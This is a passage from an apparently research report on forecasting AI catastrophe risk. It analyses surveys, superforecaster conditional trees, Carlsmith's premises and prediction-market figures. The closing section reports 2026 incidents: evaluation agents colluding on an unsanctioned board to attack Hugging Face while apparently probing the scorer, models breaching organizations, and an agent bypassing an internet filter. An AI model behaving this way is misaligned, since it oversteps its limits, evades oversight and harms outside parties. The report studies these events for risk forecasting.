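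The direction of the CX70 result may not be just an accident of averaging. Averaged ratios tend to exaggerate increases, yet the superforecasters' average for CX70 was below 1, which happened on no other question in the survey. However, there were only eight respondents, and the implied change on good news is 0.03 percentage points.

The same mixture affects the experts in the opposite direction. If half of their 46% represented a world without AGI and with almost no risk, the risk in the other half would have to be about 50% for the average to be 25%. Their relative risk of 1.5 would then greatly understate how dangerous they think unaligned AGI would be. How they divided the 46% is unknown.

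### Why the experts' averages imply only 5%

Putting the experts' averages into the formula for POM VOI gives 4.8%, about a third of the published average of 14.7%. With natural logarithms, the divergence from 16.8% is about 0.0226 for the rise to 25.2% and 0.0210 for the fall to 9.6%. Weighting these by 46% and 54% gives a VOI of 0.0217. Dividing the VOI by 0.453, the entropy of a 16.8% estimate, gives the 4.8%.

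The discrepancy arises because the researchers calculated POM VOI for each expert before taking the mean. They warn that group-level updates can look quite different. POM VOI grows much faster than the update itself, and doubling a small update roughly quadruples the score, so a few experts with large updates raise the average far above a typical expert's score.

Two invented experts whose average estimates roughly match the survey's can illustrate the effect. Both see a 46% chance that there will be no aligned AGI. Expert A puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30% and would double it to 60% on learning that there would be no aligned AGI. Expert B starts at 3.6% and would not change that estimate.

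| | Present estimate | If no aligned AGI | If aligned AGI | Relative risk of no aligned AGI | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30% | 60% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Expert B | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Mean of A and B | 16.8% | 31.8% | 4.0% | 1.5 | 17% |
| One person with the average estimate and relative risk | 16.8% | 25.2% | 9.6% | 1.5 | 4.8% |

The pair's average estimate and relative risk match the real group's, and their mean POM VOI is close to the published figure. Neither has an extreme relative risk, and the researchers likewise say that nobody in the survey gave a very high one for CX70.

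The 10% derived earlier is best read as the average proportional cut applied to an average expert. The mean of the experts' actual estimates in a world with aligned AGI could be well below it. The average estimate of the pair in the table would fall to 4% if an aligned AGI existed, because the person with the higher estimate would also make by far the larger cut. The averages published for the real experts can't distinguish such a group from one in which everyone would go from 17% to 10%, though the high POM VOI counts against the second possibility. If all six experts had started at 16.8% with a 46% chance of no aligned AGI, and all had a POM VOI of 14.7%, each would have had to expect a fall to about 4.6%.

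### Alignment judged hard, and OpenAI's announcement

VL70 has the largest relative risk of any question put to the experts. They gave it a 19% chance of coming true, which on average would multiply their estimates by 4.2. That would raise an estimate of 16.8% to 71%, and the averaging rule would then put it at about 4% if VL70 did not come true. Neither figure is safe to quote, because this time the calculation overshoots: the same averages imply a POM VOI of 43%, more than four times the reported 10.2%.

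The likely reason is that an expert's starting estimate limits the multiplier. No probability can exceed 100%, so an expert at 40% could multiply their estimate by at most 2.5. An expert who would multiply by 4.2 or more must have started below 24%, and one who would multiply by ten must have started at 10% or less. The average of 4.2 is probably high largely because one or two of the five respondents started low and would raise their estimates sharply. VL70 scored almost exactly average when measured against each expert's own answers to other questions.

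The superforecasters gave a 38% chance to VL70, the outcome in which alignment looks difficult and gets little political attention. That was twice the figure from the experts, who worry more about AI. The superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe would rise by only 30% if VL70 came true, from 0.25% to about 0.33%, and the averages imply a fall to about 0.20% if it did not. These shifts are small in absolute terms, but VL70 was the superforecasters' most informative question after the researchers adjusted for how large each person's scores generally were.

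For the OpenAI question, McCaslin and colleagues report a POM VOI of 0.28% but no relative risk. That was the highest score among the ten questions taken from public forecasting platforms, but lower than for either CX70 or VL70. How large an update this implies depends heavily on how likely the superforecasters thought the announcement was. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.26%, the group's average in this later survey, and gave the announcement a 10% chance would have to cut their risk estimate by a little over half to score 0.28%. If they gave the announcement a 1% chance, they would score only about 0.15% even if they believed it would eliminate all risk. A low POM VOI therefore doesn't mean that the superforecasters would dismiss success at aligning superintelligence. It also doesn't show that they would find the announcement reassuring, because someone who became more worried could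 get the same score.

### If none of four bad events happens

A later survey, run in February and March 2024 with a follow-up that May, asked the superforecasters about combinations of outcomes. Seven of them considered CX30, CQ30, CX50 and ZA50 together. For each of the sixteen possible combinations of yes and no, each participant estimated how likely the combination was and how likely catastrophe would be if it occurred. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and the response sheet showed participants the overall catastrophe estimate their answers implied.

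The group's implied estimate was 0.94%, higher than in the main survey largely because one participant had moved to 4.2%. The estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high, or about 0.28%, if none did. The researchers also published a simpler tree with only CQ30 and CX50, in which the estimate would halve if neither happened.

A 70% cut is far larger than any implied by the superforecasters' answers on alignment, and it shows that people who start below 1% can still make large proportional reductions. The superforecasters also thought this cut was reasonably likely to happen. If the four events were independent, the probabilities from the main survey would give about a 30% chance that none occurs. That chance would be higher if the events are positively correlated, which they probably are, since all four are signs of dangerous technology.

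The comparison with CX70 is not entirely fair, because the combination covers four events and the researchers calculated its relative risk differently. They averaged the participants' estimates before dividing, which gives the most weight to the highest estimate. A participant at 4.2% adds 0.6 percentage points to a simple average over seven people, so the 0.3 may largely reflect that person's views.

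The two kinds of good news also have different implications for how powerful AI has become. Decades without AI-caused mass deaths or power-seeking systems could mean that developers had learned to control powerful AI or that it had never arrived, and either would give a superforecaster reason to worry less. An aligned AGI, by contrast, would mean that AGI had arrived. If these superforecasters are reassured mainly by the thought that AI will remain limited, they could cut their estimates sharply after a few quiet decades and still barely react to a success in alignment.

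## Surveys and step-by-step estimates of the risk that alignment research could remove

Forecasters who consider a specific event have to guess what sort of world would have produced it. A few researchers have avoided this difficulty by asking how much of the risk comes from the alignment problem. Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk from AI at 20% and attributes three quarters of it to systems that don't do what their developers intend. A complete solution that every developer applied would then lower the estimate to 5%, and a real milestone would presumably lower it by less.

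### The risk from too little research

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers tend to be very pessimistic about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He published the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Both questions asked how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less" than it might have been. The first attributed the loss to "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Forty-four people replied, about 38%. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

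In his notes to the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to imagine a world very similar to ours except that it put a huge effort into safety research. His example was ten thousand top researchers, emulated on computers, working for 200 subjective years well before anyone builds AGI. Each answer is therefore the difference in risk between our world and that one. Roughly speaking, the median respondent thought that two million extra researcher-years would remove 20 percentage points of risk. No milestone in the conditional trees study involves nearly that much research.

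The comparison's baseline also includes any research people will do anyway, so a respondent who expects researchers to solve alignment in time should give a low answer to the first question.

Respondents' comments show that the first kind of risk is not simply a part of the second, so dividing the two medians does not establish that enough research could remove two thirds of the risk from misaligned AI. Of the 19 respondents whose comments Bensinger published next to their numbers, five gave a higher answer to the first question than to the second, and six gave a first answer that was half the second or less.

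One respondent whose first answer was the higher of the two thought that such a large research effort might also fix failures of coordination between people. Another was thinking of AI problems other than alignment that have technical solutions. A respondent who answered 20% and 90% considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient. One who answered 26% and 66% worried that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, or that alignment might be impossible or always make systems less capable.

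Two further comments concern the imaginary world itself. One respondent (25% and 30%) pointed out that a civilization willing to pause everything for such a project must also be willing to give up some competitiveness, which could remove most of the risk. Another (15% and 30%) assumed that the researchers would hand a blueprint to developers, who might ignore it. If the researchers had been building the first AGI themselves, this person's first answer would have doubled to about 30%, matching their second.

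The sample is also a problem because Bensinger recruited at organizations where many people already worried about AI. He acknowledged that an earlier online discussion, in which he had predicted high estimates, may have influenced some answers. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, and those five gave a mean answer of 80% to the second question. Without them, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. The 17 respondents who named no employer may include more MIRI staff.

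*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) found lower estimates in a similar population in August 2020. Of the 135 safety and governance researchers contacted, 75 replied. Their mean estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% and the median was 10%, although the question also covered deliberate misuse. Respondents chose from a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal. Clarke and colleagues also asked for an estimate of the risk if people from the longtermist, effective altruist and rationalist communities did no further work on AI safety or governance. This is close to the reverse of Bensinger's first question, but it combines technical research with policy work.

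Bensinger's survey is evidence that many safety researchers in 2021 thought a lot more research would help a great deal, but it doesn't show how much they expected any particular result to help.

### What machine learning researchers think of alignment work

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its answers are from December 2024, so the respondents had seen none of the AI systems released since then. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, about 10% of invited researchers responded, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at those venues.

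AI Impacts has asked survey respondents about extinction and also about a version of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It asked whether his argument points at an important problem, how hard the problem is compared with others in AI, and how valuable it is to work on today. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), 41% chose "very important". Most respondents considered the problem harder than others in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now.

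These answers are compatible with each other. *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a commentary on the results, calls it "crazy" not to rank alignment among the most important problems in the field. It also includes the objection that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way of attacking it. A researcher who accepts this objection and sees no promising approach to alignment could expect a solution to cut the risk enormously and still call the work a poor use of time. The ratings therefore don't measure how much a milestone would change someone's risk estimate.

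In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress is feasible. The survey ranks the areas by promise, measured as the product of the two scores. A funder could use the ranking to choose between areas, but even the top-ranked one might lower the risk of catastrophe by very little.

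The extinction questions look more useful, because AI Impacts has asked them in several versions. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. In the newest edition, Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

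Another version of the question covers only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which is close to the part of the risk that alignment research addresses. In 2023 the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, though it should be lower if loss of control is one of several causes. Dividing the first median by the second would attribute 200% of the risk to loss of control. Different respondents answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

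AI Impacts argues in its methodology *FAQ* that similar answers across four versions of the question make the result robust. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. But the similarity also suggests that respondents barely distinguish between a catastrophe from one particular cause and a catastrophe of any kind. If so, nobody can use the difference between versions to estimate how much risk alignment research might remove.

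Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. "P(doom)" is an informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics and only about ten from safety researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

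| Statement | All: agree | Safety researchers: mean | Academics: mean | Industry: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

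At least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both of the first two statements, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is therefore weak evidence of how large a person thinks the risk is. The third statement is more informative about alignment milestones, because someone who believes that people can always switch off a misbehaving system already has a remedy in mind and has little reason to lower their estimate when researchers find another.

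Field found that the least worried respondents tended to know the least about alignment, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about alignment. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single AI safety fellowship, and a small group that is both well read and worried could produce much of the pattern. His abstract also overstates the gap in knowledge. It says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

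Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. He takes this as a sign of entrenched worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect. People who aren't persuaded by an essay might also still respond to a working alignment method, because a research result is a different kind of evidence from an argument.

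### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report estimating the risk that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the scenario into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The premises concern AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do.

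In May 2023, Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters, published their probabilities for the same premises. Open Philanthropy funded that exercise too.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
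| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.21% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, including alignment. Multiplying their probabilities for those three gives a 42% chance that such systems are feasible and tempting to build and that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. But their probabilities for the last three premises, which cover what happens next, multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for Carlsmith. These superforecasters were skeptical of catastrophe mainly because they expected people to contain or survive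 the failures.

The superforecasters' stated probability that all six premises are true is 1%, almost five times the product in the table. One possible reason is that multiplying a group's figures can give a different result from combining each member's own product. If one person gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each, each premise averages 50% and the averages multiply to 25%, but the two people's own products average 41%. Some participants may also have raised their totals. The survey included a question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a probability well below 100%.

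On separate questions, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and, if it arrives by then, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Together, these estimates imply a 2.4% risk from this path alone. The later date may explain much of the difference from 1%, but the starting figure still ranges from 0.21% to 2.4% depending on how the questions divide up the problem.

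### Halving the alignment premise

Suppose that researchers make aligned systems much cheaper to build, and that Carlsmith's probability for alignment difficulty drops from 40% to 20% as a result. If nothing else changes, his total becomes:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 2.6%

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk halves from 5.1%. If the superforecasters' 58% falls to 29%, the product of their estimates also halves, from 0.21% to 0.10%. The relative risk is 0.5 in both cases, but Carlsmith's estimate falls by 2.6 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 0.1.

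The proportional result follows directly from the multiplication. The total is the alignment premise, p₃, times the product of the other five, K:

P(U) = p₃ × K

If K stays fixed, halving p₃ halves P(U) whatever K is, but the absolute reduction depends on K. Carlsmith's K is 0.128, so lowering the probability of the alignment premise by 10 percentage points lowers the risk by 1.3 points. The superforecasters' K is 0.0036, so the same change lowers the risk by less than 0.04 points. A forecaster who thinks alignment is difficult and dangerous to neglect can therefore still report a tiny absolute update when researchers make it easier.

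Halving the probability of any other premise would also halve the total. The calculation is therefore no reason to prefer alignment research over reducing the incentives to deploy dangerous systems, or over improving defences against systems already deployed. That choice depends on which probability is easiest to change, which Carlsmith's premises don't cover.

Because the third premise is about relative difficulty, it could remain true even after a theoretical solution like the one Rosenberg and colleagues described, if aligned systems were still very expensive or much less useful. Reaching the milestone would then hardly change the calculation.

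### Why linked premises break the calculation

Carlsmith's multiplication is valid even if the premises depend on each other, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. But changing only one probability can give the wrong result, since an event that makes alignment easier will often affect the other premises too. In every case in the table below, the probability of the alignment premise falls from 40% to 20%, and the changes to the other premises are invented.

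| What else is true | Risk before | Risk after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other premises stay the same | 5.1% | 2.6% | 50% |
| Better methods also make failures rarer (65% to 45%) | 5.1% | 1.8% | 65% |
| Developers feel safer and deploy more (incentives 80% to 90%) | 5.1% | 2.9% | 44% |
| Only the milder alignment problems go away | 5.1% | 4.1% | 20% |
| Catastrophe is also possible when alignment isn't much harder | 5.8% | 3.4% | 41% |

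The fourth row shows the smallest reduction in risk. In Carlsmith's figures, if the first three premises are true, there is about a 25% chance that the remaining premises are all true. That chance is an average over everything "much harder" could mean. Suppose that half of the alignment premise's 40% probability comes from worlds with fairly mild alignment problems, where the later premises have a 10% chance, and half from worlds with severe problems, where they have a 39% chance. If the new methods work only on the mild problems, the alignment premise's probability halves, but total risk falls by only about a fifth because the severe worlds account for the rest. Early successes in a field may well be of this kind, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

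The last row covers scenarios outside Carlsmith's six premises. His total counts only catastrophes in which alignment is much harder, so reducing that premise's probability to zero would bring the total to zero by definition. If systems that were no harder to align still had a 2% chance of causing catastrophe, perhaps because careless developers skipped the extra work, halving the premise's probability would cut the overall risk by 41% instead of 50%.

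A forecaster using Carlsmith's six premises to judge a real milestone would therefore have to re-estimate all of them, assuming researchers had reached it, and add the risk from scenarios that the premises exclude. This would be a conditional forecast, although readers could see which step had changed.

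## How estimates have changed as real results arrived

When a forecaster says that a milestone would cut their estimate of AI catastrophe by 40%, they are predicting how their own opinion would change. Researchers could test that prediction by asking the same person for an estimate before and after such a milestone. They have rarely asked anyone twice, though, and nobody appears to have done so around a published result in alignment research. Most of the evidence on how forecasters actually change their estimates therefore concerns other kinds of news.

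### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts came from various fields relevant to existential risk, according to FRI's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

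In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explains that participants considered both human extinction and a "catastrophe" that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave extinction caused by AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, Karger and colleagues reported medians of 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

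Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, reports that months of argument with prize money at stake did not bring the two groups' views together, despite the organizers' hopes. The groups disagreed most about AI.

None of the tournament's questions was about an alignment milestone. The shorter-range questions on AI mostly concerned capabilities and computing power. One was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this roughly a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050. Those are forecasts of AGI's arrival, not of the danger afterwards, but the averaging rule sets a ceiling on the second:

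P(extinction | AGI by 2050) ≤ 0.38% ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.8%

If a forecaster with both of those views learned that AGI would exist by 2050, they could not raise their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction above 1.8% without contradicting themselves, even if they thought AI could cause extinction only in that case. The calculation combines two group figures, so it describes a typical view that may not match any one person's.

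The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI has since compared some of the short-term forecasts with actual outcomes, but it has not published a second round of catastrophe estimates from the same participants.

### Seven superforecasters asked again

The conditional trees study includes a very small second round. Seven of the eight superforecasters who gave catastrophe estimates in July 2023 gave them again between February and May 2024. McCaslin and colleagues report that one raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4%, another from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five did not change theirs.

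Superforecasters usually said that a specific hypothetical warning sign would leave their estimate unchanged or raise it by up to half, yet within a year two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been events in the intervening months or thinking through sixteen scenarios. Someone who considers many routes to a disaster may well see more risk than they had assumed, even if nothing in the world has changed.

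The averaging rule makes the pattern a little suspicious. A consistent forecaster at 0.1% cannot expect either to stay at 0.1% or to jump to 0.4%, because the average of those possibilities is above 0.1%. If a jump is possible, the forecaster must expect to drift down when it doesn't come. For example, someone who expected to fall to 0.08% in an uneventful period could have given the jump only about a 6% chance:

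0.06 × 0.4% + 0.94 × 0.08% ≈ 0.1%

None of the other five reported such drift. They may have thought a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point was not worth entering. But if people keep a familiar number until something forces them to reconsider, their stated estimates won't reflect small pieces of good news, including modest progress in alignment research.

The group's average also rose by less than the published increase from 0.25% to 0.94%. The eight original estimates add up to about 2%, and the two increases add 3.5 percentage points, so the simple average for the seven people can't have been much above 0.8%. The rest of the published increase is probably because the researchers averaged the probabilities of the sixteen scenarios separately from the risk in each.

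### FRI's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since started a panel, known as LEAP, that could provide a much better comparison. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes the project as a three-year survey.

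The first question that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated was about the size of AI's effects, good or bad. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists gave probabilities that AI would reach various levels on a scale of technological importance by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

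About 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The superforecasters' average shift was larger, which counts against the idea that they ignore news about AI. The shift doesn't show whether they now think AI is more dangerous, since a more important technology could also do more good.

FRI asked the panel about catastrophe a month later, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It used almost the same definition as the 2022 tournament, a disaster that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Panelists considered a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*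 (2026) gives these median estimates from the experts:

| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The 3% from 2022 was for extinction, so comparing it with the 10% doesn't show that experts have become more worried. The comparable figure from the tournament is 12% for a catastrophe, which is higher than the panel's median even on the assumption of rapid progress. That doesn't show that experts have become less worried either, because the tournament recruited people who worked on existential risks, while the panel covers a much broader range of AI experts. This difference could easily have affected the estimates more than four years of news did.

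The two scenarios also show why a real advance in alignment might be hard to detect in a repeated survey. Suppose a panelist holds the median expert's views on 2100, considers only these two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Their catastrophe estimate is 4%:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

A year later, they think rapid progress is as likely as not, and they have also read about a safety method that they think cuts the risk by a fifth in either scenario. Their new estimate is:

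0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 1.6% = 4.8%

This person's estimate has risen from 4% to 4.8%, although they think the research helped. Without it, their estimate would be 6%. A survey that recorded only the 4% and the 4.8% would not show that benefit.

News about capabilities arrived quickly. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone whose risk estimate depends on the speed of progress had a reason to raise it, regardless of what was happening in alignment research.

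The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An event that someone already expects can't raise their estimate of catastrophe by much. If a forecaster gave the event a 70% chance, its occurrence can consistently raise that estimate by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. At 62%, the limit is about 1.6. Some panelists also expected that warning events would lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, so an accident might reassure them.

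FRI has not yet published a second round of answers to these catastrophe questions.

### A doubled median in the AI Impacts survey

In the newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Medians can jump like this when people answer in round numbers. If 51 of 100 respondents say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The actual shift may have been broader than in this example, but the smaller change in the mean suggests that the doubling exaggerates it. The two surveys also had different respondents. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 can have caused the rise.

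### The questions on Metaculus and Manifold

When FRI published the conditional trees study in August 2024, it posted the study's ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), on Metaculus. The community forecast was 1% from 44 people in January 2025 and 2% from 76 people by October 2025.

Forecasters may have changed their minds, but nearly half of the later group were new. The January forecasts were also deeply divided. Their median was 1.0% and their mean was 19.1%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. When forecasts are this divided, a few newcomers can shift the median even if nobody revises a forecast.

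Differences between similar Metaculus questions are as large as the apparent change. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, on a question by jzima (2017), but a 2% chance of AI alone reducing the population below 5,000. One person could hold both views only by thinking that a few thousand survivors were fairly likely. More likely, different people answered the two questions. A third question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, by will_aldred (2024), stood at 2% in October 2025 with 142 forecasters. The similar figure is weak evidence that AGI's arrival would hardly change the crowd's estimate, because this comparison also involves different groups and the question covers only the first five years. Forecasts for a less extreme disaster are far higher. In August 2025, a question by Tamay (2018) on whether the population will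 fall by at least 10% within any five years before 2100, from any cause, was at 35%.

McCaslin and colleagues also posted four indicator questions and four *conditional pairs*. A conditional pair collects two forecasts of the ultimate question, one assuming that an event happens and one assuming that it does not. One event is deep learning revenue doubling every two years (VL30). The other three, described earlier, are the lockouts by AI systems (CX30), the power-seeking shutdown (ZA50) and the weak response to a million deaths (CX50). None of the four is a research milestone, so even if many people forecast on the pairs, the results would not show how much an alignment breakthrough would change the public's forecasts.

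Few people forecast the indicators on Metaculus. *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 70% with 12 forecasters in October 2024, and *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9% with 16 in January 2025. The question on deaths, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), rose from 69% with 22 forecasters in December 2024 to 80% with 34 in October 2025. These last figures aren't comparable with the 6% that superforecasters gave in the study, which was the probability of both the deaths and a poor response. Metaculus forecasters assume the deaths and predict only whether the response will be poor.

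The Metaculus page for the series lists the pairs without their forecasts. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* does give figures for the same pairs, but in May 2026 only two people had traded on them:

| Event | Catastrophe estimate if it happens | Catastrophe estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| People shut out by AI systems (CX30) | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling (VL30) | 13% | 5% |
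| Power-seeking AI shut down (ZA50) | 45% | 13% |
| Inadequate response after a million deaths (CX50) | 66% | 4% |

These forecasts are consistent only if a person's present estimate of catastrophe is exactly 13%. A present estimate has to lie between the two forecasts in any pair that covers all the possibilities, so the revenue pair implies 13% or below and the power-seeking pair implies 13% or above. An estimate of exactly 13% requires certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that no power-seeking system will force a shutdown. But a year earlier, eight traders on Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* had put the chance of such a shutdown at 66%. With that probability, the power-seeking pair implies a catastrophe estimate of about 34%.

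The CX50 pair is different because both of its forecasts assume that AI has already killed a million people. Taken literally, the 4% means that the two traders would be less worried after a disaster with an adequate response than after decades without a power-seeking shutdown. This view of warning shots comes from only those two people.

### The incidents of 2026 and the study's questions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Later that month, Anthropic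 disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

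The power-seeking question in the conditional trees study, ZA50, counts only cases in which developers try "to disable or destroy" their own system after it shows any of seven behaviors. The July break-in resembles one of these behaviors, autonomous hacking. The September incident is close to another, taking steps to get around the developers' attempts to limit the system's activities.

The wording is ambiguous in two places. The agents in July were taking part in a hacking exercise, so attacking the wrong target may not count as hacking "autonomously". The meaning of disabling a system is also unclear. OpenAI moved to contain the agents in July and stopped a training run in September, but a developer can switch off every running copy of a model and restart it a month later, and a forecaster in 2023 may have imagined something more permanent.

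The deception question, ZD30, has a lower bar than McCaslin and colleagues' short summary suggests. The summary describes a conclusion that developers or experts reach "after a costly incident", but the full rules give three ways for the question to come true, and only the first requires any damage. The first requires at least $10,000 in damage and an expert panel's finding that the system was hiding or misrepresenting its plans. In the second, an unintended action by a leading laboratory's system leads to an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator, which reports that the system acted deceptively toward its developers or deployers, or may have done so. Even passive concealment counts. The third requires only that a top laboratory publicly report deceptive behavior, or something equivalent, in one of its most advanced systems.

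Whether the July incident meets the rule about inquiries depends on what the investigators concluded about concealment. Agents that use an unsanctioned message board have broken a restriction but have not necessarily tried to hide it. METR is not a regulator, so OpenAI's own findings would matter more under this rule.

Small details of a question's wording can decide whether an event counts. The expert panel's survey included a question on when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

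Nobody has reported catastrophe estimates from the same group before and after these incidents. The panel's survey ended a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the Anthropic breaches had happened by then, but the company had not yet disclosed them. Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so a reaction may eventually appear in the site's records. However, people who return to a question after a frightening news story are not a random sample of those who forecast earlier.

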